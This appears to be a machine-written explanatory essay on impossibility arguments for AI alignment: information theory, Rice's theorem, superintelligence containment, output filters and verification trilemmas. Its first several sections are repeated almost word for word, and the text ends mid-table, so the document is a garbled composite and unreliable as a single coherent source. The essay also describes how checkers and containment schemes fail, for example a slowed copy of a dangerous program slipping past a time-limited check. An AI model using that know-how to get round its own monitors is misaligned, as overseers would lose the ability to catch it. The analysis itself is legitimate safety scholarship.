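# How to weigh impossibility arguments for AI alignment that rest on information theory and finite-state premises

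## What these arguments say and the mathematics they use

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. Most alignment research tests methods and measures how well they work. A smaller literature consists of impossibility arguments, which claim that no method, including any not yet invented, can achieve some goal of alignment. For some authors the goal is to build a system that acts as intended, and for others it is to prove in advance that a given system will. A theorem that rules out the proof may still leave it possible to build such a system.

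The arguments covered here start from finite memory, from information theory or from self-reference. In plain words they run as follows:

- Bounded state: a computer with a fixed memory can be in only so many distinct conditions, and the world contains more situations than that. Some pairs of different situations must therefore leave the machine in the same condition, and it will respond identically even where people want different responses.
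- Limited channel: people convey what they want through ratings and corrections, each worth a few bits. If a full description of what they want takes more bits than all that feedback carries, the system cannot have learned it from them.
- Fixed point: suppose a checker could tell of every program whether it will ever do harm. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction, so no such checker exists.

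Most of the theorems behind these arguments are decades old and undisputed. The hard part is judging whether they apply to the AI systems in question, which takes a little mathematics.

### Measuring information

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to say which of several possible values a quantity took. If the value x has probability p(x), then

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy. A roll of a fair eight-sided die has 3 bits, since three yes-or-no questions identify the face. A toss of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, because most tosses are unsurprising. Entropy therefore depends on what the receiver already expects. The same message can give a stranger a full bit of information and give almost none to someone who knows the sender well.

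Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y),$$

where the last term is the entropy left in X once someone has seen Y. Suppose one of two answers is the better one, with even odds, and a rater names the right one nine times in ten. There is 1 bit of uncertainty before the rating and 0.47 bits after it, so the rating carried 0.53 bits.

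Channel capacity is the most mutual information that one use of a communication link can carry, whatever the sender chooses to send. A rater who picks one of two answers sends at most 1 bit per comparison, however wise the rater is. If the rater errs at random one time in ten, the limit drops to 0.53 bits. With an error-free five-point scale, the limit would be log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. These limits apply to each use, so a thousand error-free comparisons can carry up to a thousand bits. Anyone who quotes a capacity in an argument therefore also has to state how many uses the argument allows.

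The data processing inequality is the theorem that processing a signal, with no new input, cannot add information about its source. In symbols, if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). Suppose the rater with the 10% error rate passes each verdict to a clerk, who miscopies one in ten. The written record is then wrong 18% of the time, and the 0.53 bits fall to 0.32. No later analysis of the record alone can recover the lost information. But if the clerk has also read the two answers, that is new input, and the inequality no longer limits the record to the information the rater supplied.

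Fano's inequality turns a shortage of information into a chance of error. If M options are equally likely and the evidence carries I bits about the right one, then any way of guessing satisfies

$$P(\text{error}) \ge 1 - \frac{I + 1}{\log_2 M}.$$

With 1,024 equally likely options, log₂ M is 10, and the chance of error after one yes-or-no answer is at least 80%. After four answers it is at least 50%, and from nine answers on the bound is zero. The bound is loose, because at least 512 options can remain after one answer, and a guess among 512 is wrong 99.8% of the time. Within that setting, the bound can therefore understate the chance of error but not overstate it. The inequality cannot show whether a real problem consists of M equally likely options, with no prior knowledge favouring any of them.

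Unlike these quantities, which describe probability distributions, Kolmogorov complexity describes a single object. It is the length of the shortest program that produces that object. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, since a one-line loop prints it. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity near a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Of all strings of a given length in bits, fewer than one in 1,024 can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. The choice of programming language shifts these figures by a constant. One can show that an object is simple by giving a short program for it, but showing that a particular object is complex is much harder, and a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's limits how much complexity any given formal system can prove. An author who calls a particular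 thing incompressible is therefore usually assuming it, or reasoning from a distribution the thing supposedly came from.

### Finite machines and undecidable questions

A finite-state system can be in only a limited number of distinct conditions, so without new input it must eventually repeat itself. A machine with m bits of memory has 2<sup>m</sup> conditions. With 3 bits it has 8, so after at most 8 steps without input it returns to a condition it has already been in, and then repeats the same loop forever. This makes questions about its future answerable in principle, because if it has not done something by the time it starts repeating, it never will. But the number of conditions grows so quickly that at 300 bits it already exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) concludes that, in practice, nobody can carry out such a check on a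 real machine, which has billions of bits.

The halting problem is the task of finding one procedure that correctly determines, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Some cases are easy. A program that counts down from 10 to 0 stops, while one that starts at 0 and keeps adding 1 until the total is negative would run forever, given unlimited memory. Other cases are as hard as unsolved problems in mathematics. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes. The program acts only if it finds one, so predicting whether it will ever act requires settling Goldbach's conjecture.

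Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can determine whether any given program halts. Suppose D is such a procedure. We could then write a program G that takes the code of any program and runs D to find out whether that program halts when given its own code. If D returns "halts", G loops forever, and if D returns "does not halt", G stops. When G is given its own code, whatever D returns about G is false, so D is not a correct procedure. This is a diagonal argument, a proof that builds an object that differs from every entry in a supposedly complete list.

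The failure is one-sided, as Pérez-Acle stresses. If a program halts, running it long enough will confirm that, but no finite amount of running can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it never halts. "This program never does the forbidden thing" has the same logical form as "this program never halts", so a general checker can catch violations by watching a program run but cannot confirm that every program without violations will stay that way.

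Rice's theorem extends Turing's result from halting to behaviour in general. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, states that for any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm decides for every program whether it has the property. The theorem covers "returns 7 when given 3" but not "has at most 100 lines of code", which concerns the program's text and can be checked by counting lines. It also doesn't cover what a program does within a time limit. A checker that looks only at the first s steps always finishes, but *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) points out that a slow copy of a dangerous program, which wastes s steps and then runs the original, computes the same thing and passes the check.

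Turing's and Rice's theorems require programs with no fixed upper limit on memory, whereas bounded-state arguments depend on such a limit. An author who treats a system as finite in one step and as a universal computer in the next should explain how the two steps are consistent.

### The common form

Much of this literature tries to prove that a requirement of size A exceeds a resource of size B. In *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), A is the incompressible information in real-world safety rules and B is the amount a feasible network can store. In *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025), A is the number of bits needed to pick out what people want and B is the capacity of human feedback. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) computes only A, as a lower bound on the mutual information between a safe reward function (the score a system maximises) and the true one, and leaves the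 reader to infer that designers cannot supply that much information.

Fixed-point arguments fit the template less obviously because they don't involve counting bits. In them, A is the set of all questions of some kind, and B is the set of those questions that one procedure or list of rules can settle. For instance, Buono (2026) argues in *A Non-Formulable Theorem* that there is at least one theorem about its own limits that a system with finitely many rules cannot produce by itself. Many such proofs follow the pattern of Lawvere's fixed-point theorem, which *Comparing and Contrasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2025) states for ordinary sets.

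Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) based their survey, *Impossibility Results in AI*, on this template. They collected some forty results from logic, control theory, economics, machine learning and AI safety, and traced most of them to what they call capacity disparity, a mismatch in size between two related things. They sorted the results into five groups by mechanism.

| Group | What is too large | What is too small | Example |
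|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All truths, or all questions about programs | What a formal system can prove or an algorithm can decide | Gödel's, Turing's and Rice's theorems |
| Indistinguishability | Inner states that could lie behind the data | Differences that show up in the data | Inferring a person's preferences from behaviour alone |
| Induction | Models that fit the experience so far | The experience available | No-free-lunch theorems: averaged over all possible problems, no learning method beats another |
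| Trade-offs | Properties people want together | Properties one design can have together | Arrow's theorem on voting rules |
| Intractability | Computation a solution takes | Memory and time available | Limits on efficient learning |

The disparity is easiest to measure in the last group and hardest in trade-offs, where "size" is closer to a metaphor. Arrow's theorem, for example, shows that a few attractive conditions on a voting rule cannot all hold together, which is hard to describe as a shortage of anything. Limited-channel arguments belong mostly with indistinguishability and induction, and fixed-point arguments with deduction. Bounded-state arguments can fall under intractability or indistinguishability, depending on whether the objection is that memory runs out or that two situations look alike.

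Brcic and Yampolskiy also mark several entries in their survey as unproven, including Goodhart's law (the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it), and they found that some theorems are too specific or carry hidden assumptions that limit their use. Their most telling example is a proof that humanity cannot control a superior intelligence. The proof relies on a self-referential paradox about obeying explicit commands, and they note that it would also apply to human beings, and even to an agent's attempt to control itself. People do control themselves, imperfectly, so the control that the proof rules out must be stricter than the kind anyone relies on.

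In an argument that follows the template, a reader can check whether A is smaller than claimed, whether B is larger, and whether the gap matters less than it seems. Suppose a target takes 20 bits to specify and the learner receives exactly 19 of them. The learner can't be certain of the target, but only two candidates remain, and a random guess between them is right half the time. If the learner receives only 2 bits, more than 250,000 candidates remain. A exceeds B in both cases, so a reader can tell little from the inequality alone about how bad the result will be.

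### From containment to the papers of 2026

The recent literature starts with *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021). They ask whether people could keep a superintelligence (a machine far beyond the best human minds) from doing harm by checking each program before the machine runs it. For any program T and input I, they construct a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then carries out some harmful action. The new program does harm exactly when T halts, so a procedure that could recognise harm in every program would solve the halting problem. Alignment here therefore means detecting harm perfectly in advance. To extend the result from programs in general to superintelligence, they separately assume that such a machine must be able to simulate any program, on input as complex as the world.

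A preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), had circulated for more than four years by then. Its abstract called containment impossible in principle, which the journal version narrowed to "total containment". The text of the journal version is also much milder than the title. In it, Alfonseca and colleagues say that undecidability does not make every program unpredictable, and that in the best case a checker would be left with "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate".

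The press coverage was less mild, and within weeks it drew a reply from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the mathematics and attributes its core to Rice's work of 1953. It objects that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular programs and can write them to be predictable. Engineers could in principle build an AI system that never runs arbitrary subroutines. As far as the theorem goes, I find this objection hard to answer, although the reply grants that a system that is predictable in principle can still be too complicated for anyone to predict.

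## What these arguments say and the mathematics they use

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. Most work on it tests methods and measures how well they do. A smaller literature presents impossibility arguments, which conclude that no method, including any not yet invented, can achieve a particular goal of alignment. Authors differ on the goal. Some mean building a system that acts as intended, while others mean proving in advance that a given system will. A theorem that rules out such a proof may not rule out building the system.

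Some of these arguments start from finite memory, some from information theory and some from self-reference. In plain words they run as follows:

- Bounded state: a computer with a fixed memory can be in only so many distinct conditions, and the world contains more situations than that. Some pairs of different situations must therefore leave the machine in the same condition, and it will respond identically even where people want different responses.
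- Limited channel: people convey what they want through ratings and corrections, each worth a few bits. If a full description of what they want takes more bits than all that feedback carries, the system cannot have learned it from them.
- Fixed point: suppose a checker could tell of every program whether it will ever do harm. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction, so no such checker exists.

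Most of the theorems behind these arguments are decades old and undisputed. Judging whether they apply to the systems in question is harder and requires a little mathematics.

### Measuring information

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to say which of several possible values a quantity took. If the value x has probability p(x), then

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A toss of a fair coin has 1 bit of entropy. A roll of a fair eight-sided die has 3 bits, since three yes-or-no questions can identify which of the eight faces came up. A toss of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, because the result is easier to predict. Entropy therefore depends on what the receiver already expects, so the same message can carry a full bit for a stranger and almost no information for someone who knows the sender well.

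Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y),$$

where the last term is the entropy left in X once someone has seen Y. Suppose one of two answers is the better one, with even odds, and a rater names the right one nine times in ten. There is 1 bit of uncertainty before the rating and 0.47 bits after it, so the rating carried 0.53 bits.

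Channel capacity is the most mutual information that one use of a communication link can carry. A rater who picks one of two answers sends at most 1 bit per comparison, however wise the rater is. If the rater errs at random one time in ten, the limit drops to 0.53 bits. An error-free five-point scale would raise it to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. These limits apply to each use, so a thousand error-free comparisons can carry up to a thousand bits. An argument that relies on a capacity therefore also needs a stated number of uses.

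The data processing inequality is the theorem that processing a signal, with no new input, cannot add information about its source. In symbols, if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). Suppose the rater with the 10% error rate passes each verdict to a clerk, who miscopies one in ten. The written record is then wrong 18% of the time, and the 0.53 bits fall to 0.32. No later analysis of the record alone can recover the difference. But if the clerk has also read the two answers, that is new input, and the inequality no longer limits the record to the information the rater supplied.

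Fano's inequality turns a shortage of information into a chance of error. If M options are equally likely and the evidence carries I bits about the right one, then any way of guessing satisfies

$$P(\text{error}) \ge 1 - \frac{I + 1}{\log_2 M}.$$

With 1,024 options, log₂ M is 10. After one yes-or-no answer, the chance of error is at least 80%. After four it is at least 50%, and from nine answers on the bound is zero. The bound is loose and can understate the chance of error. For example, after one answer that halves the options, 512 remain and a guess is wrong 99.8% of the time. The calculation also assumes that all M options are equally likely, with no prior knowledge favouring any of them, which may not hold for a real problem.

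Kolmogorov complexity describes a single object, whereas the quantities above describe probability distributions. It is the length of the shortest program that produces the object. The choice of programming language shifts this length by at most a constant. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, since a one-line loop prints it. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity near a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Of all strings of a given length, fewer than one in 1,024 has a program that saves more than ten bits. A short program is enough to show that an object is simple. Showing that a particular object is complex is much harder, and a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's limits how much complexity any given formal system can prove. An author who calls a particular object incompressible is therefore usually assuming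 it, or reasoning from a distribution the object supposedly came from.

### Finite machines and undecidable questions

A finite-state system can be in only a limited number of distinct states, so without new input it must eventually repeat itself. A machine with m bits of memory has $2^m$ states. With 3 bits it has 8, so after at most 8 steps on its own it returns to a state it has already been in, and then repeats the same loop for ever. In principle, we can therefore answer questions about its future by watching it until it repeats, because anything it has not done by then it will never do. But at 300 bits the number of states already exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) concludes that nobody can carry out such a check on a real machine, which has billions of bits.

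The halting problem is to find one procedure that correctly determines, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Some cases are trivial. A program that counts down from 10 to 0 stops, and one that keeps adding 1 until the total turns negative never stops if it has unlimited memory. Other cases are as hard as open problems in mathematics. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that runs through the even numbers above 2 and opens a safe only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Predicting whether the safe will ever open requires settling Goldbach's conjecture.

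Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure exists for deciding whether a program halts. Suppose D is such a procedure. We can then write a program G that takes the code of any program and runs D to find out whether that program halts when given its own code. If D returns "halts", G loops forever, and if D returns "does not halt", G stops. When G is given its own code, it does the opposite of what D returns, so D is not a correct procedure. This is a diagonal argument, a proof that builds an object which differs from every entry in a supposedly complete list.

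Pérez-Acle stresses that the failure is asymmetric. If a program halts, running it long enough will confirm that it does. No finite run can confirm that a program will go on forever, and no other kind of evidence can confirm it for every such program. "This program never does the forbidden thing" has the same logical form as "this program never halts", so a general checker can catch every violation by watching the program run, but it cannot confirm that every safe program is safe.

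Rice's theorem extends Turing's result from halting to behaviour in general. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) explains in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem covers "returns 7 when given 3" but not "has at most 100 lines of code", which concerns the program's text and can be checked by counting lines. It also doesn't cover what a program does within a time limit, because a checker that looks only at the first s steps always finishes. However, *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) points out that such a checker misses a slow copy of a dangerous program, which wastes s steps and then runs the original, computing the same thing.

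Turing's and Rice's theorems both require programs with no fixed memory limit, while bounded-state arguments assume a fixed limit. An author who treats a system as finite in one step and as a universal computer in the next should explain how both steps can be true.

### The common form

Many of these papers define a requirement of size A and a resource of size B, then prove that A exceeds B. In *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), A is the incompressible information in real-world safety rules and B is the amount of information a feasible network can store. In *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025), A is the number of bits needed to pick out what people want and B is the capacity of human feedback. The main theorem of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a lower bound on A, which is the mutual information between a safe reward function (the score a system maximises) and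 the true one.

Fixed-point arguments fit the template less obviously, since they don't involve counting bits. In these arguments, A is the set of all questions of some kind, and B is the set of those questions that one procedure or one list of rules can settle. For instance, Buono (2026) argues in *A Non-Formulable Theorem* that there is at least one theorem about its own limits that a system with finitely many rules cannot produce by itself. Lawvere's fixed-point theorem, which *Comparing and Contrasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2025) states for ordinary sets, captures the pattern that many such proofs share.

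Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) based their survey, *Impossibility Results in AI*, on this template. They collected some forty results from logic, control theory, economics, machine learning and AI safety, sorted them by mechanism into five groups, and traced most of them to what they call capacity disparity, a mismatch in size between two related things.

| Group | What is too large | What is too small | Example |
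|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All truths, or all questions about programs | What a formal system can prove or an algorithm can decide | Gödel's, Turing's and Rice's theorems |
| Indistinguishability | Inner states that could lie behind the data | Differences that show up in the data | Inferring a person's preferences from behaviour alone |
| Induction | Models that fit the experience so far | The experience available | No-free-lunch theorems: averaged over all possible problems, no learning method beats another |
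| Trade-offs | Properties people want together | Properties one design can have together | Arrow's theorem on voting rules |
| Intractability | Computation a solution takes | Memory and time available | Limits on efficient learning |

The disparity is easiest to measure under intractability and hardest under trade-offs, where "size" is closer to a metaphor. For example, Arrow's theorem shows that a short list of attractive conditions on a voting rule is contradictory, which is hard to describe as a shortage of anything. Limited-channel arguments belong mostly with indistinguishability and induction, and fixed-point arguments with deduction. Bounded-state arguments can go under intractability if the problem is that memory runs out, or under indistinguishability if the problem is that two situations look alike.

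Brcic and Yampolskiy also mark several entries in their survey as unproven, including Goodhart's law (the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it), and they found that some theorems are too specific or carry hidden assumptions that limit their use. Their most telling example is a proof that humanity cannot safely control a superior intelligence. It relies on a self-referential paradox about explicit commands, and they note that it would also apply to control over human beings, and even to an agent's control over itself. People do control themselves, imperfectly, so the proof must rule out a stricter kind of control than the kind anyone relies on.

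In an argument that fits the template, a reader can check whether A is smaller than the author supposes, whether B is larger, and whether the gap matters less than it seems. Suppose a target takes 20 bits to specify. If the learner receives 19 of them exactly, certainty is impossible, but only two candidates remain and a random guess is right half the time. If it receives only 2, more than 250,000 candidates remain. A exceeds B in both cases, so a reader can infer little from the inequality alone about how bad the result will be.

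### From containment to the papers of 2026

The recent literature starts with *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), in which Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues ask whether people could keep a superintelligence (a machine far beyond the best human minds) from doing harm by checking beforehand whether what it is about to run would be harmful. For any program T and input I, they construct a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when T halts on I, so a procedure that could recognise harm in every program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Alignment here therefore means perfect advance detection of harm. Extending the result from programs in general to superintelligence requires a separate assumption, that such a machine must be able to simulate any program, on input as complex as the world.

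A preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), appeared more than four years before the journal version. In the preprint's abstract, Alfonseca and colleagues called containment impossible in principle, but in the journal version they narrowed this to "total containment". They also made the claim much milder than the title by explaining that undecidability does not make every program unpredictable, and that in the best case a checker would have "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate".

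Popular summaries made stronger claims, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre in Cambridge, published a reply within weeks. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the mathematics and traces its core to Rice's theorem of 1953. CSER objects that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular programs and can write them to be predictable. They could, in principle, build an AI system that never runs arbitrary subroutines. This objection seems decisive as far as the theorem goes, although CSER grants that a system can be predictable in principle and still too complicated for anyone to predict in practice.

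Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) developed a similar idea into a proposal in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They define a model as aligned if its outputs, given its inputs, pass a fixed test. No single procedure can decide this for every model, but designers can build provably aligned systems from a finite set of operations already proved aligned, and can require every system to stop after finitely many steps. Gumbau Mezquita replies that such a restriction settles the question for one fixed machine at a time and guarantees nothing about what a self-modifying machine will become.

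In 2025 Yao and Cao added storage and channel capacity to the discussion. By July 2026 *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) referred to a growing body of work on formal impossibility results. Buono followed in September. Pérez-Acle, two further papers on verifying safety, and Großmann's overview, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), appeared in November. The overview draws on Agarwal, Yao, Alfonseca and colleagues, and Ball and colleagues. There are fewer independent arguments than papers. Pérez-Acle is unusually open about this and lists the parts taken from earlier work: Turing's and Rice's theorems, a standard theorem on self-referring programs, and the reduction from halting to harm that Alfonseca and colleagues used.

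### What people use the arguments for

People draw conflicting practical conclusions from these results. One is to halt development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a passage that Großmann quotes, holds that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until someone has solved alignment. If a proof shows that alignment has no solution, that pause becomes permanent. Yao's list of options includes a weaker version, which is to limit capability to a level where people can still verify safety.

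Another conclusion is that the method should change. Melo and colleagues want designers to build the guarantee into a system's architecture instead of training an arbitrary model and trying to align it afterwards. Yao also lists new approaches that do not check behaviour against a specification fixed in advance. The remaining option on Yao's list is to accept some residual risk and manage it. Großmann reaches a similar conclusion, treating safety as a continuing task that combines technical alignment with political and institutional measures.

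Yao presents all these options as a trilemma forced by a single set of theorems, so the theorems don't determine which one to choose. The choice depends on how much harm would follow from going without the guarantee. Someone who believes a single failure could be fatal will treat a small but positive error rate as a reason to stop, while someone who expects failures to be recoverable will consider it normal in engineering.

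## Stating exactly what is claimed to be impossible

Anyone deciding whether to go without a guarantee must first know which guarantee the proof rules out. Brcic and Yampolskiy define an impossibility theorem as one showing that nobody can solve a problem "as described in the claim", so a small change in the description can make an impossible task routine. Authors sometimes describe the task differently in the theorem than in the title or the last paragraph. The quickest way to notice the difference is to rewrite the argument as numbered premises and a single conclusion, with every "all" and "some" written out.

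### Premises and conclusion

*The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023) is an essay short enough to rewrite in full. Its example is a guarantee that a language model will never output a sentence advocating violence, and its argument comes to this:

1. For every program T and every input x, there is some language model that narrates the steps of T in harmless sentences and advocates violence if and only if T halts on x.
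2. No single procedure determines correctly, for every program and every input, whether the program halts.
3. Therefore no single procedure determines correctly, for every language model and every input, whether the model will ever advocate violence.
4. Therefore nobody can prevent language models from advocating violence.

The claim about judging language models follows from the two premises, by the same reduction from the halting problem that Alfonseca and colleagues used. The claim about prevention doesn't follow without another premise, that anyone who can build a model that never advocates violence can also judge every other model. That premise is false, because a model that answers every prompt with the current temperature never advocates violence, and its builder can know this without a general procedure for judging models.

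The essay nevertheless presents the impossibility of prevention as "a mathematical fact". It then concedes that most alignment researchers only want to make bad behaviour less likely across a wide range of situations. The proof does not address that goal.

The "all" or "some" is often harder to find. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that "any sufficiently expressive" formal AI system will show undecidable behaviour. This argument has two premises. The first is that for every system of a certain expressive power, there is some kind of question about its behaviour that no procedure answers correctly in every case. The second, which the paper assumes, is that every artificial general intelligence must be such a system. Because the first premise covers only "some" kind of question, many other questions about the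 same system may have easy answers, possibly including the ones that matter for safety.

### Four choices that change the claim

Suppose a law firm wants an email assistant that never sends a client's file to an outsider. An author who calls this impossible could mean different things, depending on four choices.

| Choice | Options for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Task | Build an assistant that doesn't leak files; verify that an assistant doesn't leak them; or keep it from leaking them as it changes |
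| Systems | Find one method that works for every assistant anyone could write, or deal only with the one the firm uses |
| Inputs | Cover every possible sequence of emails, or only the emails the firm receives |
| Error | Allow no leak ever, or fewer than one leak per million emails |

Together these give 24 different goals. A proof that a goal is impossible also rules out harder versions of it. For example, if no assistant can keep leaks below one in a million, then no assistant can avoid them entirely. But a proof that no assistant can avoid leaks entirely gives no reason to think that keeping them below one in a million is impossible.

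The choice of task also determines how much an author has to prove. An author can show that no method verifies every assistant by producing, for each proposed method, one assistant that it gets wrong, and this assistant may be designed specifically to defeat the method. Showing that nobody can build a safe assistant requires proving that every possible assistant is unsafe. The theorems derived from Turing's and Rice's work prove the first kind of claim and have very little bearing on whether a safe assistant can be built.

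Keeping a system aligned is a separate task because a guarantee about today's version may no longer hold after the system rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether its next change will preserve a given safety property. Again, such a property can still be proved for some systems. For example, if an assistant can change itself only by adding names to a list of people it will not write to, a short proof shows that it will never write to anyone on the original list, even though its behaviour changes with each addition.

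When a claim is restricted to the inputs that occur, it matters who chooses those inputs. The ordinary emails a firm receives are a tiny and fairly predictable part of all possible emails. But an attacker who can try thousands of messages will look for one that causes a leak, and a rare input can then become common. A guarantee about typical inputs may therefore give little protection to a system under attack.

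### What Rice's theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem denies that a certain kind of universal checker exists. If V stands for a checking procedure and M for a program, the theorem rules out

$$\exists V\ \forall M:\ V(M)\ \text{is correct},$$

that is, one procedure that judges every program correctly. It doesn't rule out

$$\forall M\ \exists V:\ V(M)\ \text{is correct},$$

that is, for each program, some procedure that judges it correctly. The second statement is always true, for a slightly silly reason. For any one program the right answer is either yes or no, so either the procedure that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" is correct. This is no help in finding out which. But it does mean that undecidability always concerns an infinite family of questions, and that a single question about a single program can't be undecidable in this sense.

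For a single program, the question is whether someone can find a proof. Sometimes this is easy. A program that converts its input to capital letters and prints the result will never print a lower-case letter, and anyone who reads its code can prove it. But whichever trustworthy formal system we use, some programs that run forever have no proof that they do. If they all had one, we could run any program while searching through all possible proofs, and eventually either the program would stop or the search would find its proof. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. However, engineers don't need a proof for every safe program, only for one that does the job.

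Melo, Máximo and colleagues base their case on this distinction in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), the journal version of their 2024 proposal. They test alignment with a fixed judge function J, which takes an input and an output and returns 1 if the output is acceptable.

No single procedure can verify every model against J, but they describe a system for which the guarantee is easy. Take any model M that always finishes, and pass each of its outputs through the judge:

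$$F(i) = \begin{cases} M(i) & \text{if } J(i, M(i)) = 1,\\ o^{+}(i) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where o⁺(i) is a stock reply that J accepts for input i. As long as J also finishes, the combined system F returns only acceptable outputs, on every input and with no errors. Nobody has to predict what M will do, because the judge looks at each output after M has produced it. This result also contains an "every", since it holds for every model that finishes, including models that no one can verify.

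The guarantee depends on the judge, J, being correct. Melo and colleagues assume that it is, and they acknowledge that defining a correct judge is the main practical difficulty. The stock replies can also make the system less useful. Because J judges one output at a time, it can miss harm that builds up when someone runs the model in a loop as an agent. For example, a thousand individually acceptable messages to the same person may amount to harassment. The loop might also never end, so Melo and colleagues want a counter that forces the whole system to stop.

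As an alternative to using a filter, the paper mentions testing a network on all $2^L$ possible inputs of L bits. A 100-character prompt takes about 800 bits, and $2^{800}$ is roughly $10^{241}$, so this works only for very small inputs.

They conclude that the undecidability result "does not mean that it is impossible to construct" a provably aligned AI. This is logically correct, but the article contains no experiments on whether anyone can build a capable general-purpose system this way. Gumbau Mezquita's objection about self-modifying machines concerns keeping a system aligned and does not refute the result about building one.

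### Soundness, completeness and tractability

Verification itself can fail in more than one way. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, considers procedures that take a system and return "aligned" or "unaligned", and lists three properties people would want from them:

- Soundness: the procedure never passes a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it never rejects an aligned system, where alignment covers every possible input.
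- Tractability: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

Agarwal argues that a procedure can have any two of these but never all three. The argument combines two theorems. One is that a sound and complete procedure cannot be tractable. For ordinary feedforward networks, this rests on a known result that checking even simple properties is NP-complete, so a fast general method would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast solution. For systems that can run any program, it follows from Rice's theorem. Agarwal notes that deployed language models do not strictly belong to that class because they have fixed context windows and finite precision, so the result about networks is the relevant one for them.

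According to the other theorem, a sound and tractable procedure cannot be complete, because it can test only finitely many inputs, and two systems may agree on all of those and differ elsewhere. Agarwal illustrates this with a system that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only for x between 0.04 and 0.06. A procedure that tests no input in that interval can't tell them apart, so to stay sound it has to reject both.

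Agarwal also calculates a minimum size for the problem. With n test inputs, some gap between neighbouring inputs (or at an end of the range) spans at least 1/(n+1) of the range. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems lies in the middle of that gap, the checker wrongly rejects all aligned systems in an interval covering at least 1/(2(n+1)) of the range. That minimum is 5% for 9 tests and 0.05% for 999, so in this example the shortfall never reaches zero but shrinks quickly as tests are added.

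In the calculation, the test inputs are fixed before the boundary is set. If the checker knows that the boundary is at 0.05, it can run a single test at x = 0.05. An output of 1 means that θ is below 0.05 and the system is aligned, and an output of 0 means that it is misaligned, unless θ is exactly 0.05. A checker that can also read θ in the system's code can compare it with 0.05 directly, which is sound, complete and fast. The theorem's proof therefore needs the premise that the checker learns about the system only from its outputs on finitely many inputs, and Agarwal's definition of a verification procedure does not contain that premise.

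The checker in Agarwal's own experiment does more than this. It calculates a guaranteed range of outputs for a whole region of inputs at once, without trying individual points. The network had 32 hidden units and was trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere on a square of inputs. The checker certified a region covering 49% of the square, which contains infinitely many inputs, and returned no verdict for regions of 64% or more. Methods like this give looser ranges as networks grow, and reading a large network's parameters directly reveals little. For large networks, the theorem about computing time is the more serious obstacle, although it concerns the hardest networks and a particular network may be easier to check.

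The trilemma is more useful as a list of what remains possible. Even trivial checkers are consistent with it. One that always returns "aligned" is complete and tractable, and one that always returns "unaligned" is sound and tractable.

| Property given up | What people can still have | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Exact solvers that are right in both directions for simple requirements on networks with bounded inputs | Exponential time in the worst case, so they suit moderate-sized parts such as embedded controllers |
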